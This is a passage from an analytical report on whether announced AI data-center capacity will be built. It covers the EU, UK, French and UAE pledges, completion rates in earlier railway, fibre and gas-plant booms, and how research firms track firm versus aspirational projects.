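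The Emirati money is for a 1.4 GW campus in the Paris region, which MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment fund, announced in May 2025 with the state investment bank Bpifrance, Nvidia and the French AI company Mistral. The partners chose Fouju, southeast of the capital. They planned to start construction in the second half of 2026 and begin operating in 2028, with the full 1.4 GW coming later. With chips included, the campus would cost roughly €37 billion to €47 billion, depending on whether 1.4 GW refers to facility power or IT power. Both estimates fall within the pledged range, so the pledge is at least consistent with the planned capacity.

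Brookfield's best-known site is a former air base near Cambrai, in northern France, where its subsidiary Data4 plans up to 1 GW. Together, the Cambrai and Fouju campuses would provide up to 2.4 GW, compared with perhaps 3.3 GW for the whole €109 billion. Neither campus was meant to supply much capacity before 2028.

France has a better claim than Britain to be able to power such plans. It exported a record 89 TWh of electricity on balance in 2024, mostly because its nuclear plants produced more than the country needed. That is an average of about 10 GW:

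89 TWh ÷ 8,760 hours ≈ 10 GW

Even with a national electricity surplus, a data center at Fouju needs a substation. The government listed 35 suitable sites in February 2025, and the state-controlled grid operator RTE offered faster connections at some of the largest. This is the most convincing example of a pledge helping to coordinate projects, since the same state can identify the land, direct the grid operator and bring in a public bank.

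Mistral offers the clearest example of capacity that is already running. It announced plans for its own data center south of Paris at the time of the summit, and by July 2026 it was running one of the largest AI data centers in the EU at its Paris campus, according to McNeil. Mistral develops the computing capacity and is its main user, so it didn't need to find a tenant. The campus doesn't show that the foreign pledges are on course, because those pledges have separate funding and sites.

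### Abu Dhabi's 5 GW campus

Of the four governments, the UAE's has promised the most power at one site and has the most construction there so far. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) describes a 5 GW campus covering 10 square miles of Abu Dhabi, with nuclear, solar and gas power. G42, an AI company controlled by the country's national security adviser, would build it, and American companies would help operate it. Its computing capacity would go to American hyperscalers and approved cloud providers.

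The first phase of the planned 5 GW is Stargate UAE, a 1 GW cluster for OpenAI's use. OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE* promised the first 200 MW in 2026, the only part of the 5 GW that had a near-term date. In return, the UAE agreed to invest in Stargate's American sites.

The other 4 GW was much less certain. G42's Talal Al Kaissi said the company was in "deep discussions" with American hyperscalers about it, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *From Oil to AI*. Semafor's *Massive Stargate UAE data center takes shape* (2025) names Google and Microsoft among the companies in advanced talks. Gulf News' *New update on Stargate UAE* reports that neither the rest of the 1 GW cluster nor the wider campus had a confirmed completion date. G42 expected the cluster to be finished roughly three years from October 2025.

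Crews began clearing land for the first 200 MW of Stargate UAE in June 2025, within a month of the announcement. In December 2025, Khaldoon Al Mubarak, who runs the Abu Dhabi sovereign wealth fund Mubadala, said that more than 5,000 workers were on site and that the 200 MW would be ready in the third quarter of 2026 (Kamel, 2025, *Stargate UAE's first phase to be completed in third quarter of 2026*). Gulf News reports that the developer had bought the equipment with long lead times and received some of it.

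By June 2026 the date had moved to "before the end of this year", according to TradeArabia's *Largest AI campus outside of US to open in Abu Dhabi*. That is up to three months later than Al Mubarak's date but still within OpenAI's original promise, which covered all of 2026. In late October, EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* reported that the 200 MW was still expected during the year.

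Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE*, updated on 18 November 2026, lists no capacity in operation and estimates that both buildings of the first stage would start up on 1 December. The estimate is weaker than Epoch AI's work on the Texas sites because the latest satellite image is from November 2025. Epoch AI compared the two buildings with a similar data center in the emirate of Ajman, which was more than a year late and due in December 2026. The Abu Dhabi buildings looked three to six months behind it but were progressing faster. If that gap didn't close, they would start between March and June 2027. The officials' statements make an earlier start likely, but the public evidence doesn't establish that any of the 200 MW was running in early December.

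**Chips.** The campus also needed American permission to import its processors. In November 2025, U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* authorized G42 to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, subject to security and reporting conditions. Al Mubarak said the country then had a "couple of thousand" chips. The approval was a big step, but at 2.2 kW per chip it covered less than 40% of the first stage:

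35,000 × 2.2 kW ≈ 77 MW

A second decision, set out in *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (Federal Register, 2026), loosened the limit. From 10 July 2026, the Emirati government, certain American AI companies and two Emirati ones can receive advanced chips without a licence. The two Emirati companies must become American companies by 6 April 2027 or apply again to keep this permission. If G42 is one of the two, the need for permission is unlikely to hold back the first 200 MW of Stargate UAE, because most of the chips for it should have arrived by then. It could still affect the other 800 MW, which will need chips after the deadline.

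A bigger threat came from Iran, which began firing missiles and drones at Gulf states after American and Israeli air strikes in early 2026. In March the attacks damaged two Amazon data centers in the UAE and one in Bahrain. In a video published in April, Iran's armed forces named Stargate UAE as a possible target. The site is near an air base that hosts American troops.

*UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times, reports that officials were now likely to spread the 5 GW over several sites across the country and were considering air defenses and underground buildings. Two people briefed on the plans expected the $30 billion first phase to continue with some added protection. G42 said that work was going as planned and that the project's details were under continuous review. Reuters couldn't establish how the changes would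 affect costs or dates.

Spreading the campus out makes military sense but makes the original pledge somewhat less credible, because each new site has to repeat early work such as clearing desert and building power lines. The government can speed up that work, but supplying the power is a large commitment. At full capacity, the campus could use as much electricity as a quarter of the country's current demand, according to Zanon (2026), in *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet*. Its 5 GW is also close to the 5.6 GW output of Barakah, the country's only nuclear plant, which already has other customers.

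Epoch AI's median forecast for the full 1 GW cluster is January 2028, nine months earlier than the late-2028 date G42 gave in October 2025. The cluster needs eight more 100 MW buildings, and the November 2025 image showed no clear sign that work on them had begun. The first two buildings took about 18 months, so to meet Epoch AI's date, the last of the eight would have had to start by about July 2026, during a war and a redesign. G42's date is therefore safer. The remaining 4 GW had no confirmed customers, no dates and, since September, no settled location.

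### The four pledges compared

| | EU gigafactories | UK zones and Stargate UK | France | UAE campus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays | €10 billion public, €20 billion hoped for from investors | Mostly private companies | Mostly private companies and foreign funds | G42 and partners, $30 billion for the first 1 GW |
| What is binding | About €1 billion committed (July 2026) | Zone status; OpenAI only agreed to "explore" buying chips | Depends on each investor; the total binds nobody | Building work and equipment orders for the first stage |
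| Site | Chosen through bids | Culham, Cobalt Park, Blyth | Fouju, Cambrai and others | Near Abu Dhabi; later phases probably elsewhere |
| Power | About 1.5 GW of IT power if all seven have 100,000 chips | Culham 100 MW, later 500 MW; Stargate UK about 18 MW, later 68 MW | Fouju 1.4 GW, Cambrai up to 1 GW | 200 MW, then 1 GW, then 5 GW |
| Date | 2028 to 2030 at the earliest | First Stargate UK chips due in early 2026 | Fouju from 2028 | First 200 MW in 2026 |
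| Latest status | No gigafactory built; call opened in July 2026 | Stargate UK paused in April 2026 | Mistral's separate Paris campus running by July 2026 | 0 MW listed as running on 18 November 2026 |

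## Railways, optical fibre and gas power plants: what earlier booms announced and built

Most of the pledges and projects described so far are too recent to have a final outcome. Earlier infrastructure booms have one, and the records of three are good enough to separate what companies announced, what they built and what customers used. British railway companies of the 1840s never built about two fifths of the lines Parliament had authorised. American telecom companies around 2000 laid their optical fibre but had far too little traffic to fill it. American power companies of the same period cancelled many gas plants but still finished more than the country needed.

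### British railways in the 1840s

A railway company needed an Act of Parliament before it could force landowners to sell, so an authorised line was roughly at the stage of a data center that has its permits. Galton (1859), in *Report to the Lords of the Committee of Privy Council for Trade*, worked out for the government what had become of each year's lines:

| Year of Act | Miles authorised | Formally abandoned by end of 1858 | Open by end of 1858 | Share open |
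|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1844 | 805 | 0 | 792 | 98% |
| 1845 | 2,700 | 56 | 2,389 | 88% |
| 1846 | 4,538 | 1,065 | 2,214 | 49% |
| 1847 | 1,354 | 439 | 317 | 23% |
| Total | 9,397 | 1,560 | 5,712 | 61% |

Another 2,125 miles were neither open nor abandoned. The companies' powers to buy land and build had lapsed on 1,979 of those, so almost none of the missing 39% was going to be built. The lines that opened often took years, and only 30% of the mileage from 1846 was open by the end of 1850.

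*Collective hallucinations and inefficient markets*, by the mathematician Andrew Odlyzko (2010), gives a similar completion rate for a much earlier date, about 60% of almost 12,000 miles by 1852. That total apparently includes some 2,000 miles that were open before the boom. Without them, Galton's figures give about 52% for the same date.

Completion looks far worse if the count starts from announcements. In November 1845 The Times listed 1,238 new railway projects from that year, and 335 others later petitioned Parliament, according to Campbell (2010), in *Leveraging the British Railway Mania*. Promoters submitted about 800 schemes by that month's deadline. UK Parliament's *Fire and steam* counts more than 700 railway bills in 1846, and Galton counts 270 Acts, some of which probably authorised no new line. So at most 17% of the projects got an Act, and about half of the authorised mileage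 opened:

0.17 × 0.49 ≈ 8%

This estimate is rough because it multiplies a share of projects by a share of miles. But it puts that year's completion rate for announced railways below a tenth, compared with about half for authorised ones.

So many companies could start at once because investors paid for their shares in instalments, a deposit first and then "calls" for the rest. If a £20 share with a £1.50 deposit rose by £1.50 on the first day, an investor who had paid only the deposit would have doubled their money, while one who had paid in full would have made 7.5%. Campbell found that subscribers to new railways in 1845 who sold on the first day made 107% on average, and would have made about 7% on fully paid shares.

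By the end of 1845, investors in 186 newly listed railway companies had paid £15.6 million of the £158 million they had committed. That was enough to finance 18 or 19 of the companies completely. The companies were to collect the rest through *calls*, which were demands for further instalments as construction went on. Investors who ignored a call could lose their shares or be sued.

Railway companies made most of their calls on shareholders for money between 1846 and 1848. Railway construction accounted for 6.7% of Britain's GDP in 1847, and many shareholders could raise the money only by selling shares, often in other railways. A share price index that Odlyzko reproduces fell by 64% between July 1845 and October 1849. In October 1848, several leading companies announced that they would drop much of their planned construction. The number of people building railways fell from 188,000 in May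 1848 to 59,000 two years later.

Many companies kept building even so. Odlyzko explains that they had already spent so much that finishing a line for a small return seemed better than getting nothing. Prospectuses had led investors to expect dividends of about 8% of the money paid in, but the new railways that opened were paying 1.9% by the end of 1850.

The most useful part of this record for AI data centers is the fall in the completion rate between railways authorised in 1845 and those authorised in 1846. The best routes were taken first, and the later companies had to collect instalments from their shareholders in a worse market. A forecaster who applied the 1845 completion rate to the 1846 Acts would have expected about 4,000 miles of railway, but only 2,214 were built. Projects announced late in the current boom will probably also have a lower completion rate than the early ones, for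 similar reasons.

Small deposits are also a weak sign of commitment today. The prepayment that Fermi's unnamed customer promised would cover a smaller share of construction costs than railway investors' deposits did.

The railway comparison is weaker for the largest buyers. Railway companies' calls for capital fell mainly on individual shareholders, whereas Microsoft can pay for much of its construction out of earnings. Neoclouds and developers without an anchor tenant are more like the railway companies because they depend on continued outside funding.

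Rich, well-informed backers make a project more likely to be finished, but not more likely to be profitable. Campbell and Turner, in *Dispelling the Myth of the Naive Investor during the British Railway Mania*, found very few naive investors in the shareholder records. Railway insiders invested substantial sums of their own and did no better than other experienced investors.

A resemblance to the 1840s also doesn't mean that a crash is coming. Britain had a railway boom in the 1830s, about half the size of the 1840s one. Share prices sank while the companies were still building, and sceptics predicted ruin. Most of the lines then opened, and by the mid-1840s they were paying decent dividends. Supporters of the next boom cited this as a reason to ignore the sceptics. The two booms looked much alike during construction, but they differed in how much traffic the finished lines could earn from.

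### American optical fibre around 2000

Odlyzko estimates that American companies spent on the order of $100 billion on new long-distance fibre networks. They laid the cable, but much of it stayed *dark*, meaning that nobody attached the lasers and other equipment that send data through it.

Between the end of 1997 and the end of 2001, the length of fibre in American long-distance networks grew about fivefold. Over the same period, equipment that sends many colours of light down one strand raised the capacity of each strand about a hundredfold. Demand grew about fourfold:

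- Potential capacity: 5 × 100 = 500 times
- Potential capacity for each unit of traffic: 500 ÷ 4 = 125 times

Many people in the industry believed that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days. The US Department of Commerce repeated the figure in an April 1998 report and attributed it to UUNET, one of the largest network operators. It implies this growth:

2^(365 ÷ 100) ≈ 12.5 times a year

Internet traffic actually grew about 100% a year, according to Odlyzko's *Internet growth*. UUNET's claims between 1998 and 2000 seem to have been mostly about its network's capacity, but others repeated them as claims about traffic. Reading a neocloud's contracted power as its active power is much the same mistake.

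A second error was to apply the internet's growth rate to the whole network. At the end of 1997 the internet used only about 10% of long-distance bandwidth. Private data lines and voice calls used about 45% each, and they were growing by 40% and 10% a year. Four years at the true rates gives:

0.10 × 2⁴ + 0.45 × 1.4⁴ + 0.45 × 1.1⁴ ≈ 4 times

This matches the actual growth in demand. If the internet had grown 12.5-fold a year, it alone would have reached roughly 2,500 times the size of the entire 1997 network. Someone who believed the claim would have thought a 500-fold increase in capacity was too small.

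Digging the trench accounts for most of the cost of a fibre route, so companies often laid four empty pipes and pulled cable through only one. Some later used the spare pipes for better fibre and never lit the original strands, so not all of the dark fibre was a mistake.

Forecasters similarly overestimated the internet's demand for electricity. In May 1999 Peter Huber and Mark Mills argued in Forbes that the internet already used 8% of American electricity, and that the digital economy could use half within a decade. Jonathan Koomey and colleagues at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory checked the estimate device by device and concluded that it was about eight times too high. For example, Huber and Mills had allowed about 1,000 watts for a typical PC and its peripherals, several times what most of them drew. By 2010 data centers used about 2% of American electricity, and all computing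 used far less than half.

Analysts can now start from metered loads and satellite images of cooling equipment, so Koomey's rebuttal does not show that today's AI forecasts are eight times too high. But people still confuse the power equipment could draw with the power it does draw. ERCOT's finding that data centers drew only half the power they had requested is a milder example of the same problem.

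The fibre boom suggests that energized capacity is not proof of demand. Companies could build every announced data center on time and still find too few customers for the computing. There was little sign of this in autumn 2026, when Microsoft told investors that demand for its cloud still exceeded supply. To detect a change early, a forecaster would need to track how heavily the chips are used and what they rent for, since falling demand would not show up in the number of buildings.

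A glut of AI computing would differ from the fibre glut mainly because chips lose their value faster. Fibre can lie unused in the ground for a decade and still carry traffic. Servers and networks make up about two thirds of the cost of an AI data center, and newer chips can make them uncompetitive within a few years. Spare computing capacity also costs much more than an extra pipe laid while a trench is open. A company that doubts its demand therefore has good reason to finish the building and delay the chips. If it has already installed them, waiting for demand to catch up will recover much less of the investment than it did with fibre.

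### American gas power plants, 1998 to 2004

The gas boom followed the opening of wholesale electricity markets to competition. Developers built *merchant plants*, which sell power at market prices and often have no long-term customer. In *Boom-Bust and Financial Pressures in the Energy Industries*, written in the middle of the bust, Platt expected the boom to add some 290 GW of gas-fired capacity in the ten years from 1998. This was a good forecast, as the net increase between 1999 and 2006 was over 250 GW.

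Companies had planned considerably more. According to Public Utilities Fortnightly's *Why it happened?*, they dropped almost a quarter of their planned turbine capacity within six months of the news, in October 2001, that regulators were investigating the energy trader Enron. In July 2002 a consultant at Cambridge Energy Research Associates told a hearing that companies had cancelled or postponed nearly 82 GW since January, as the Los Angeles Times (2002) reported. The two periods overlap only in part, but if the figures describe roughly the same cancellations, the plans had totalled about 330 GW:

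82 GW ÷ 0.25 ≈ 330 GW

Completions peaked in the same year as this wave of cancellations. Power Magazine's *Stressed merchant industry hopes for better days* gives the capacity of all new American power plants:

| Year | Brought online |
|---|---|
| 2002 | 77.1 GW |
| 2003 | 50.7 GW |
| 2004 | 27.0 GW |
| 2005 | 20.0 GW |

These four years add up to 175 GW. Normal growth in demand would have supported 25 to 30 GW a year, according to ENR's *Power Reaches High Plateau*, or 100 to 120 GW over the period. The industry overbuilt even though it cancelled projects on a huge scale, because most of the cancelled plants were not yet under construction.

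Permits were a poor guide to which plants would be built. By October 2004, developers had withdrawn or put on hold 15 of the 30 plants that Ohio had approved since 1998, according to the Associated Press's *Companies back off plans for adding power plants*. The Missouri utility Aquila had planned to build a plant on a 218-acre field at Nashport to run at times of high demand, but it gave up before breaking ground.

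Equipment orders were better evidence than permits of how much would be built, but they also overstated it. *Footnote to History*, an account of the business that Westinghouse sold to Siemens, reports that annual turbine sales passed 60 GW, compared with a peak of 9 to 10 GW in the 1980s. Manufacturers were rationing factory space and made buyers sign reservation agreements with non-refundable deposits. Developers still cancelled, presumably because losing a deposit cost less than finishing an unprofitable plant. Buyers of on-site power systems for data centers now prepay to hold their places in much the same way.

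Heavy borrowing made the reversal sudden. Oil & Gas Journal's *Uncertain future looms for North America's intertwined natural gas and power markets* reports that developers had easily financed plants with 80% debt. On a $500 million plant, the owners would have put in $100 million, which a 20% fall in the plant's value would wipe out. After Enron's collapse, lenders stopped financing such plants. Platt also attributes the reversal to high gas prices, the California power crisis and too many plants in markets such as Texas and New England.

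Cancellations in 2002 had little effect on what opened that year but reduced the totals for 2004 and 2005. The same delay should apply to data centers, so a wave of cancelled AI projects would be a reason to lower forecasts for 2028 or 2029 before lowering those for next year. A loss of credit can reduce openings sooner if it stops work on half-finished sites, and this risk is greatest for developers with heavy debts.

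AI data centers also have far more signed demand than the merchant plants had, including the hundreds of billions of dollars of computing that OpenAI has reportedly committed to buy. Unlike a merchant plant, which depends on next summer's market price, a landlord with a 15-year lease depends on the tenant's ability to pay. OpenAI's commitments were about 15 times its annual revenue.

The surplus of power plants did not last either. By 2006 Power Magazine expected spare capacity to decline sharply in eight of ten North American grid regions. A gas plant finished in 2002 could sit idle for four years and still have most of its working life left, but a chip left idle that long would have to compete with much newer ones.

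### Completion rates in the generator queues

The best measured completion rate for projects that exist mostly on paper comes from the queues in which proposed power plants wait for a grid connection. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory has collected these queues from across the United States. Rand, Manderlink and colleagues (2025), in *Queued Up*, give the outcomes by the end of 2024:

| Requests counted | Capacity operating | Capacity withdrawn |
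|---|---|---|
| All plants, requested 2000–2019 | 13% | 77% |
| Gas | 17% | 82% |
| Wind | 15% | 79% |
| Solar without batteries | 9% | 72% |
| Plants with a connection agreement signed 2000–2021 | 42% | 43% |

The laboratory's July 2026 edition, which the American Public Power Association summarises, adds another year of requests, and its results are almost the same. Of the capacity requested from 2000 to 2020, 13% was operating by the end of 2025 and developers had withdrawn 75%. More than 40% still withdraw after signing an agreement.

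The completion rate by number of projects is higher, at about 19%, because large requests fail more often, as they also seem to in the Texas large-load queue. In the edition by Rand and colleagues, the average request was for about 160 MW, compared with about 110 MW for the average completed one.

These rates fit Atkinson's estimate of five to ten data-center requests for every data center built. One completion in 19% of cases means about five requests for each plant, and 13% of capacity means nearly eight gigawatts requested for each one built. Applied to the 474 GW of requests in ERCOT's territory, 13% would give:

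474 GW × 0.13 ≈ 62 GW

That is a plausible order of magnitude, but it doesn't indicate when the capacity would be built. The plants used to calculate the 13% rate had at least five years to get built, and the typical wait from request to operation now exceeds five years. Data centers may also differ from power plants in several ways, some of which would raise the rate and others lower it.

Connection costs matter much less to a data center than to a power plant. Rand and colleagues name expensive grid upgrades as a likely reason for withdrawals. Upgrades costing $200 million would add 10% to the cost of a $2 billion power plant, which may turn a profit into a loss. They would add about 0.5% to the cost of a gigawatt of IT power, which Epoch AI estimates at $38 billion, and most developers would pay that to avoid a delay. Once data centers have a customer, they should therefore be more likely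 than power plants to be completed.

However, duplicate requests are common among data centers and probably lower their completion rate. Wind and solar developers also file speculative requests, but each project needs a windy or sunny site, and the developers are less likely to be competing for a single tenant. The completion rate per request could therefore be lower for data centers than for generators, even if the rate per real project is higher.

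A power plant has to connect to the grid to sell to it, so leaving the queue normally ends the project or sends it back to the start, but a data center can withdraw and build its own gas engines or fuel cells. Some generators also withdrew for reasons that don't apply to data centers. Interconnection.fyi's *Check out the Latest LBNL Queued Up Data (through EOY 2025)* attributes part of the wave of withdrawals in late 2025 to changes in federal tax law.

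New queue rules can shrink the total capacity in a queue without much change in what gets built. PJM's active generator queue fell from 424 GW in 2023 to 31 GW in June 2026, according to S&P Global (2026). PJM had closed it to new requests in 2022 while it cleared the backlog under stricter rules. When it started the first cycle of the new process, 715 projects with more than 200 GW qualified for study. The earlier fall did not mean that plans for power plants had collapsed, and a fall in ERCOT's data-center total after its audit could be misread in the same way.

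Data centers probably have the clearest advantage once agreements are signed. A developer with an anchor tenant, an agreement and equipment on order has more to lose by withdrawing than a solar developer still looking for someone to buy its power, so 42% is probably too low for such a project. But Texas regulators count data centers with signed contracts at 100% when they plan transmission lines, and no rate in the generator queues is close to that.

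## How trackers tell firm projects from aspirational ones

Several research firms try to predict, project by project, which of today's data centers will open, because forecasters can't determine this from an earlier boom's completion rate. In 2026, two of these firms disagreed publicly about how much of the year's new capacity would be late. They were counting different sets of projects. News reports made the dispute harder to follow by mixing worldwide figures with American ones, and late projects with cancelled ones.

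### Where the "half" came from

On 24 February 2026, *Data center outlook* (Wang, 2026), from the market-research firm Sightline Climate, counted at least 16 GW of capacity due to open that year, in about 140 projects. About 5 GW was under construction. The other 11 GW had no visible construction, although data centers of this kind typically take 12 to 18 months to build. Developers had missed their dates for 26% of the capacity due in 2025, so Wang thought it "wouldn't be surprising" if 30 to 50% of the 2026 capacity was late.

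Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026) made clear that these figures were worldwide, and they measured delays rather than cancellations. Sightline knew of nine cancelled projects, about 1% of the 777 on its list. The true number is probably higher because developers often drop projects quietly, but the data did not suggest that half of the year's projects would be cancelled. Sightline invited that reading with its headline, which warned that half of the 2026 pipeline "may not materialize".

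On 1 April Bloomberg published American figures from the same firm. According to Tom's Hardware's *Half of planned US data center builds have been delayed or canceled* (2026), about 12 GW was due in the United States in 2026, and about a third of it was under construction. Bloomberg expected close to half of the planned projects to be delayed or cancelled. Tom's Hardware reported this as a forecast in its text, but its headline presented the delays and cancellations as having already happened. Futurism (2026) wrote that the projects not yet under construction would likely be cancelled. TechSpot (2026) presented the worldwide total of 16 GW and 140 projects as American.

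The claim was still circulating in the autumn. On 20 October, the Colorado television station KRDO asked in the headline of *Tech companies need more data centers* (2026) why nearly half of "all planned projects" were delayed or cancelled. By then the claim also omitted the year, so Sightline's estimate for the 16 GW due in 2026 was being applied to all planned data centers.

*Up to 50% of data center capacity slated for 2026* (Patrizio, 2026), published in July, adds no evidence to the February report. It cites a firm called Currence, which expected 30 to 50% of the year's capacity to be late, but Currence is Sightline under a new name, as its founders explain in a letter to readers (Zou and Taylor, *The IPO boom is back, baby!*). The figures were the same 777 projects, with 190 GW in total, 16 GW due and 5 GW under construction. They were also out of date, because the founders' letter,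 from about June, already mentions more than 1,000 announced projects.

In the same letter, Zou and Taylor also write that roughly half of announced American capacity will never be built. Readers could easily confuse this with the first estimate, since both figures are about half, but this one covers all announced projects in the United States, whatever their dates. A project can miss 2026 and still open in 2027, so neither estimate supports the other.

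### SemiAnalysis's reply

Knuhtsen and colleagues at SemiAnalysis answered on 18 June with two objections. First, they said Sightline's list lacked most of the real construction. Using satellite images, they counted more than 5 GW under construction on the two largest hyperscalers' own sites, excluding other developers' projects. Second, they said nearly all the capacity at risk was at an early stage and never had a realistic 2026 date. SemiAnalysis puts such projects in 2028 or later.

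The first objection is weaker than it looks. Sightline's 5 GW was a worldwide figure, and a third of the 12 GW due in the United States would be only 4 GW. More importantly, the 5 GW covered only sites due to open in 2026. A hyperscaler can have many gigawatts under construction for 2027 and 2028, and Knuhtsen and colleagues don't say how much of their total was due in 2026.

Counts of everything under construction are much higher than 5 GW, and they vary. *The data center boom* (MSCI, 2025) put the worldwide total at more than 47 GW in December 2025. *AI Data Center Build Advances at Full Speed* (Arnold, 2026) gives BloombergNEF's September count as over 23 GW of IT capacity. *Datacenters 2027* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Knuhtsen and Patel, 2026) reported 60 GW in October 2026. Some of the spread is real growth, and some comes from measuring different kinds of power. The firms probably also differ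 on when construction begins, so a campus with one building under way and nine planned could count as 0.1 GW or 1 GW.

A comparison with the investment bank Jefferies gives better evidence that Sightline's list was incomplete. Sightline counted nearly 6 GW that came online in 2025, while Jefferies counted 8.9 GW, according to New Kerala's *AI Data Center Demand Outstrips Supply Despite Record Hyperscaler Spending* (2026). If both figures cover new capacity worldwide, Sightline found about two thirds of it.

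The list also over-represents optimistic schedules. It includes only projects of more than 50 MW announced since January 2024, so any project on it with a 2026 date was scheduled to open within three years of its announcement. Going from land purchase to delivery can take more than four years. A data center announced in 2022 that opened on schedule in 2026 would not be on the list.

Sightline's own numbers are hard to reconcile without some missing construction. If 30 to 50% of the 16 GW was late, the rest would open on time:

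- 50% late: 16 × 0.5 = 8 GW on time
- 30% late: 16 × 0.7 = 11.2 GW on time

Only 5 GW was under construction in February. For Sightline's forecast to hold, another 3 to 6 GW would have to be completed within ten months at sites with no visible work, but Sightline's typical building time is at least 12 months. If its data were complete, 11 of the 16 GW, or 69%, would be late. Either the forecast understated the delays or Sightline suspected that it was missing some construction.

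The second objection is stronger. Announcements like CloudBurst's and Data City's did put gigawatts into public databases with dates that nobody who knew construction would have accepted. But Sightline didn't accept the dates either, because it argued that developers would miss them. The two firms agreed that most of the 11 GW would not open in 2026 but disagreed about whether to call it late. A study of how well developers keep their promises should count that capacity as late, though a forecast of the year's new capacity should have left it out in January.

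Even the low end of Sightline's range for 2026, eight gigawatts, is a third more than Sightline counted in 2025. Wang told Axios that 2026 was on track to beat the previous year's record.

As evidence for their numbers, Knuhtsen and colleagues report that over six months their forecast for the end of 2026 changed by only about 1% for data centers that North American hyperscalers build themselves and by less than 5% for rented ones. This is weak evidence, because a steady forecast can still be wrong. Their CoreWeave forecast is easier to check. They expected the company to have 1.7 GW of active power by the end of 2026, which only matched its own guidance at the time. CoreWeave had passed that level by the end of the third quarter, so the forecast was, if anything, slightly low.

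Both firms sell their data, and both gain if customers believe that free estimates are unreliable. SemiAnalysis also blames the disputed figures on databases built with AI coding tools that repeat any claim in a press release, but it doesn't show that Sightline worked this way. Sightline says that AI software collects its data and analysts add context, which could be careful or careless depending on how much the analysts check.

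### What each kind of record misses

Trackers differ mainly in whether they start with announcements and remove the weak projects, or start with physical or legal evidence. SemiAnalysis' *Datacenter Industry Model* follows more than 5,000 facilities and uses different evidence for each stage: first property records and permits, then satellite images of groundwork and buildings, then utility filings for the power supply, and finally chip shipments. SynMax compares developers' stated start dates with satellite images. Wood Mackenzie's *US data center pipeline* covers projects with any activity, from planning to commissioning, since January 2023.

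| Tracker | What it covers | Main evidence | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Currence, formerly Sightline | 777 projects over 50 MW, 190 GW (February 2026) | Announcements and other sources that AI software collects | Sold, with a free summary |
| SemiAnalysis | More than 5,000 facilities worldwide | Property records, permits, utility data, satellite images | Sold |
| SynMax | American data centers and their start dates | Satellite images | Sold |
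| Wood Mackenzie | 331 GW of disclosed US plans (first quarter of 2026) | Developers' and utilities' disclosures | Sold |
| Epoch AI | 96 large AI data centers, 15.1 GW of IT power (November 2026) | Satellite images, permits, company documents | Public |

A database of announcements is quick to build and covers projects that have barely started, but it misses those that companies keep quiet. Cleanview's *How we identified 500+ planned data centers* explains that data centers, unlike power plants, have no public queue to download, and that Meta has worked through a holding company called Wildcat LLC. Because speculative developers want publicity to attract tenants and hyperscalers want to avoid it when buying land, these databases can include too many weak projects and too few strong ones.

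News about opposition to data centers has a similar problem. Sightline counted more than ten new proposals for state moratoriums, or temporary bans, in one month. Knuhtsen and colleagues checked how much capacity such bans would affect and found that four Indiana counties had enacted one by April 2026, but none of them had a data center. In Maine, the governor vetoed what would have been the first statewide ban, but developers had planned less than 5 MW there. A tracker that counts bans without checking what they would stop can easily overestimate the capacity at risk.

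**Permits and utility records** can reveal a project before its developer announces it, and applicants have to give engineers and regulators more detail than they give the press. The records are scattered across thousands of local websites, some of which publish scanned documents with handwritten notes. SemiAnalysis uses software to read them and requests data on power use under freedom of information laws, which require public bodies to release documents.

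A permit allows a developer to build but doesn't require it to. Utility records also miss campuses that plan to operate without the grid. On Sightline's list, less than 10% of projects had on-site generation, alone or combined with a grid connection, but they accounted for nearly half of the capacity. Almost half of the projects had not disclosed how they would get power, so a tracker can't tell which utility's records to search for information about them.

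Satellite images are most useful for showing that construction has not started. In September 2025, SynMax checked a 50 MW data center in Warrenton, Virginia, with a stated opening date of 30 June 2026. The latest image showed no land clearing, and SynMax gave the project practically no chance of opening on time. Only nine months remained, and a site like this normally needs 12 to 18.

A finished building is harder to interpret. The Federation of American Scientists warns that a warehouse can have the same footprint as a data hall. Analysts need images with pixels of 50 centimetres or less to tell the two apart by their cooling and power equipment. Such images cost from about $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometre, while free ones are usually older or coarser. The federation also cites the researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who argued in 2024 that images reveal little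 about the number, type or power use of a site's chips.

Thermal images resolve part of that objection, but they can be ambiguous. A cold roof, like the one SynMax found at Vineland, can mean that the chips are missing or just idle that day, and heat from a generator yard may come from tests of the backup power.

Epoch AI relies on much the same images as the commercial trackers, but it publishes its reasoning for each site, including the assumptions behind its dates. Outsiders can therefore find its mistakes. Oracle's post about Abilene, for example, led Epoch AI to halve its estimate of the capacity running there. Paid databases may offer more frequent images and cover more sites, but the public cannot check those of their estimates that reach the news. Epoch AI's list, however, is far too small to measure the whole industry.

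**Company disclosures.** Few companies publish the status of their own sites. According to Latitude Media (2026), the developer QTS lists the status of each project on its website. It had announced nearly 5 GW since January 2024, and about a quarter of that, due by the end of 2025, was still under construction in early 2026. Amazon and Meta share no such timelines.

This openness makes QTS look worse than companies that publish no dates, because outsiders can't tell when those companies are late. Differences in disclosure may also explain part of Sightline's finding that delays were most pronounced among smaller and newer developers. Inexperience is a likely cause, and the histories of Denton and Vineland support it. But new developers also need to advertise dates to attract tenants and investors, so outsiders can see more of their delays.

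Trackers also define delay differently. Property broker JLL's *2026 Global Data Center Outlook* (2026) reports that over half of projects faced delays in 2025, while Sightline's figure for that year was 26% of capacity. Both may be right, because a building that slips from March to September has faced a delay but still opens in the year its developer promised. A project can also lose three months during design and make them up during construction.

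### Wood Mackenzie's 331 GW

Wood Mackenzie, an energy research firm, has the most widely quoted count of American plans. In March 2026 one of its analysts told Fortune (2026) that the pipeline had reached 241 GW at the end of 2025, up 159% in a year. Only a third of the projects were under active development, and the analyst expected many of the others never to be built. The next edition, which the American Public Power Association summarises, put the total at 331 GW after the first quarter of 2026, with about 40% under active development:

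331 GW × 0.40 ≈ 132 GW

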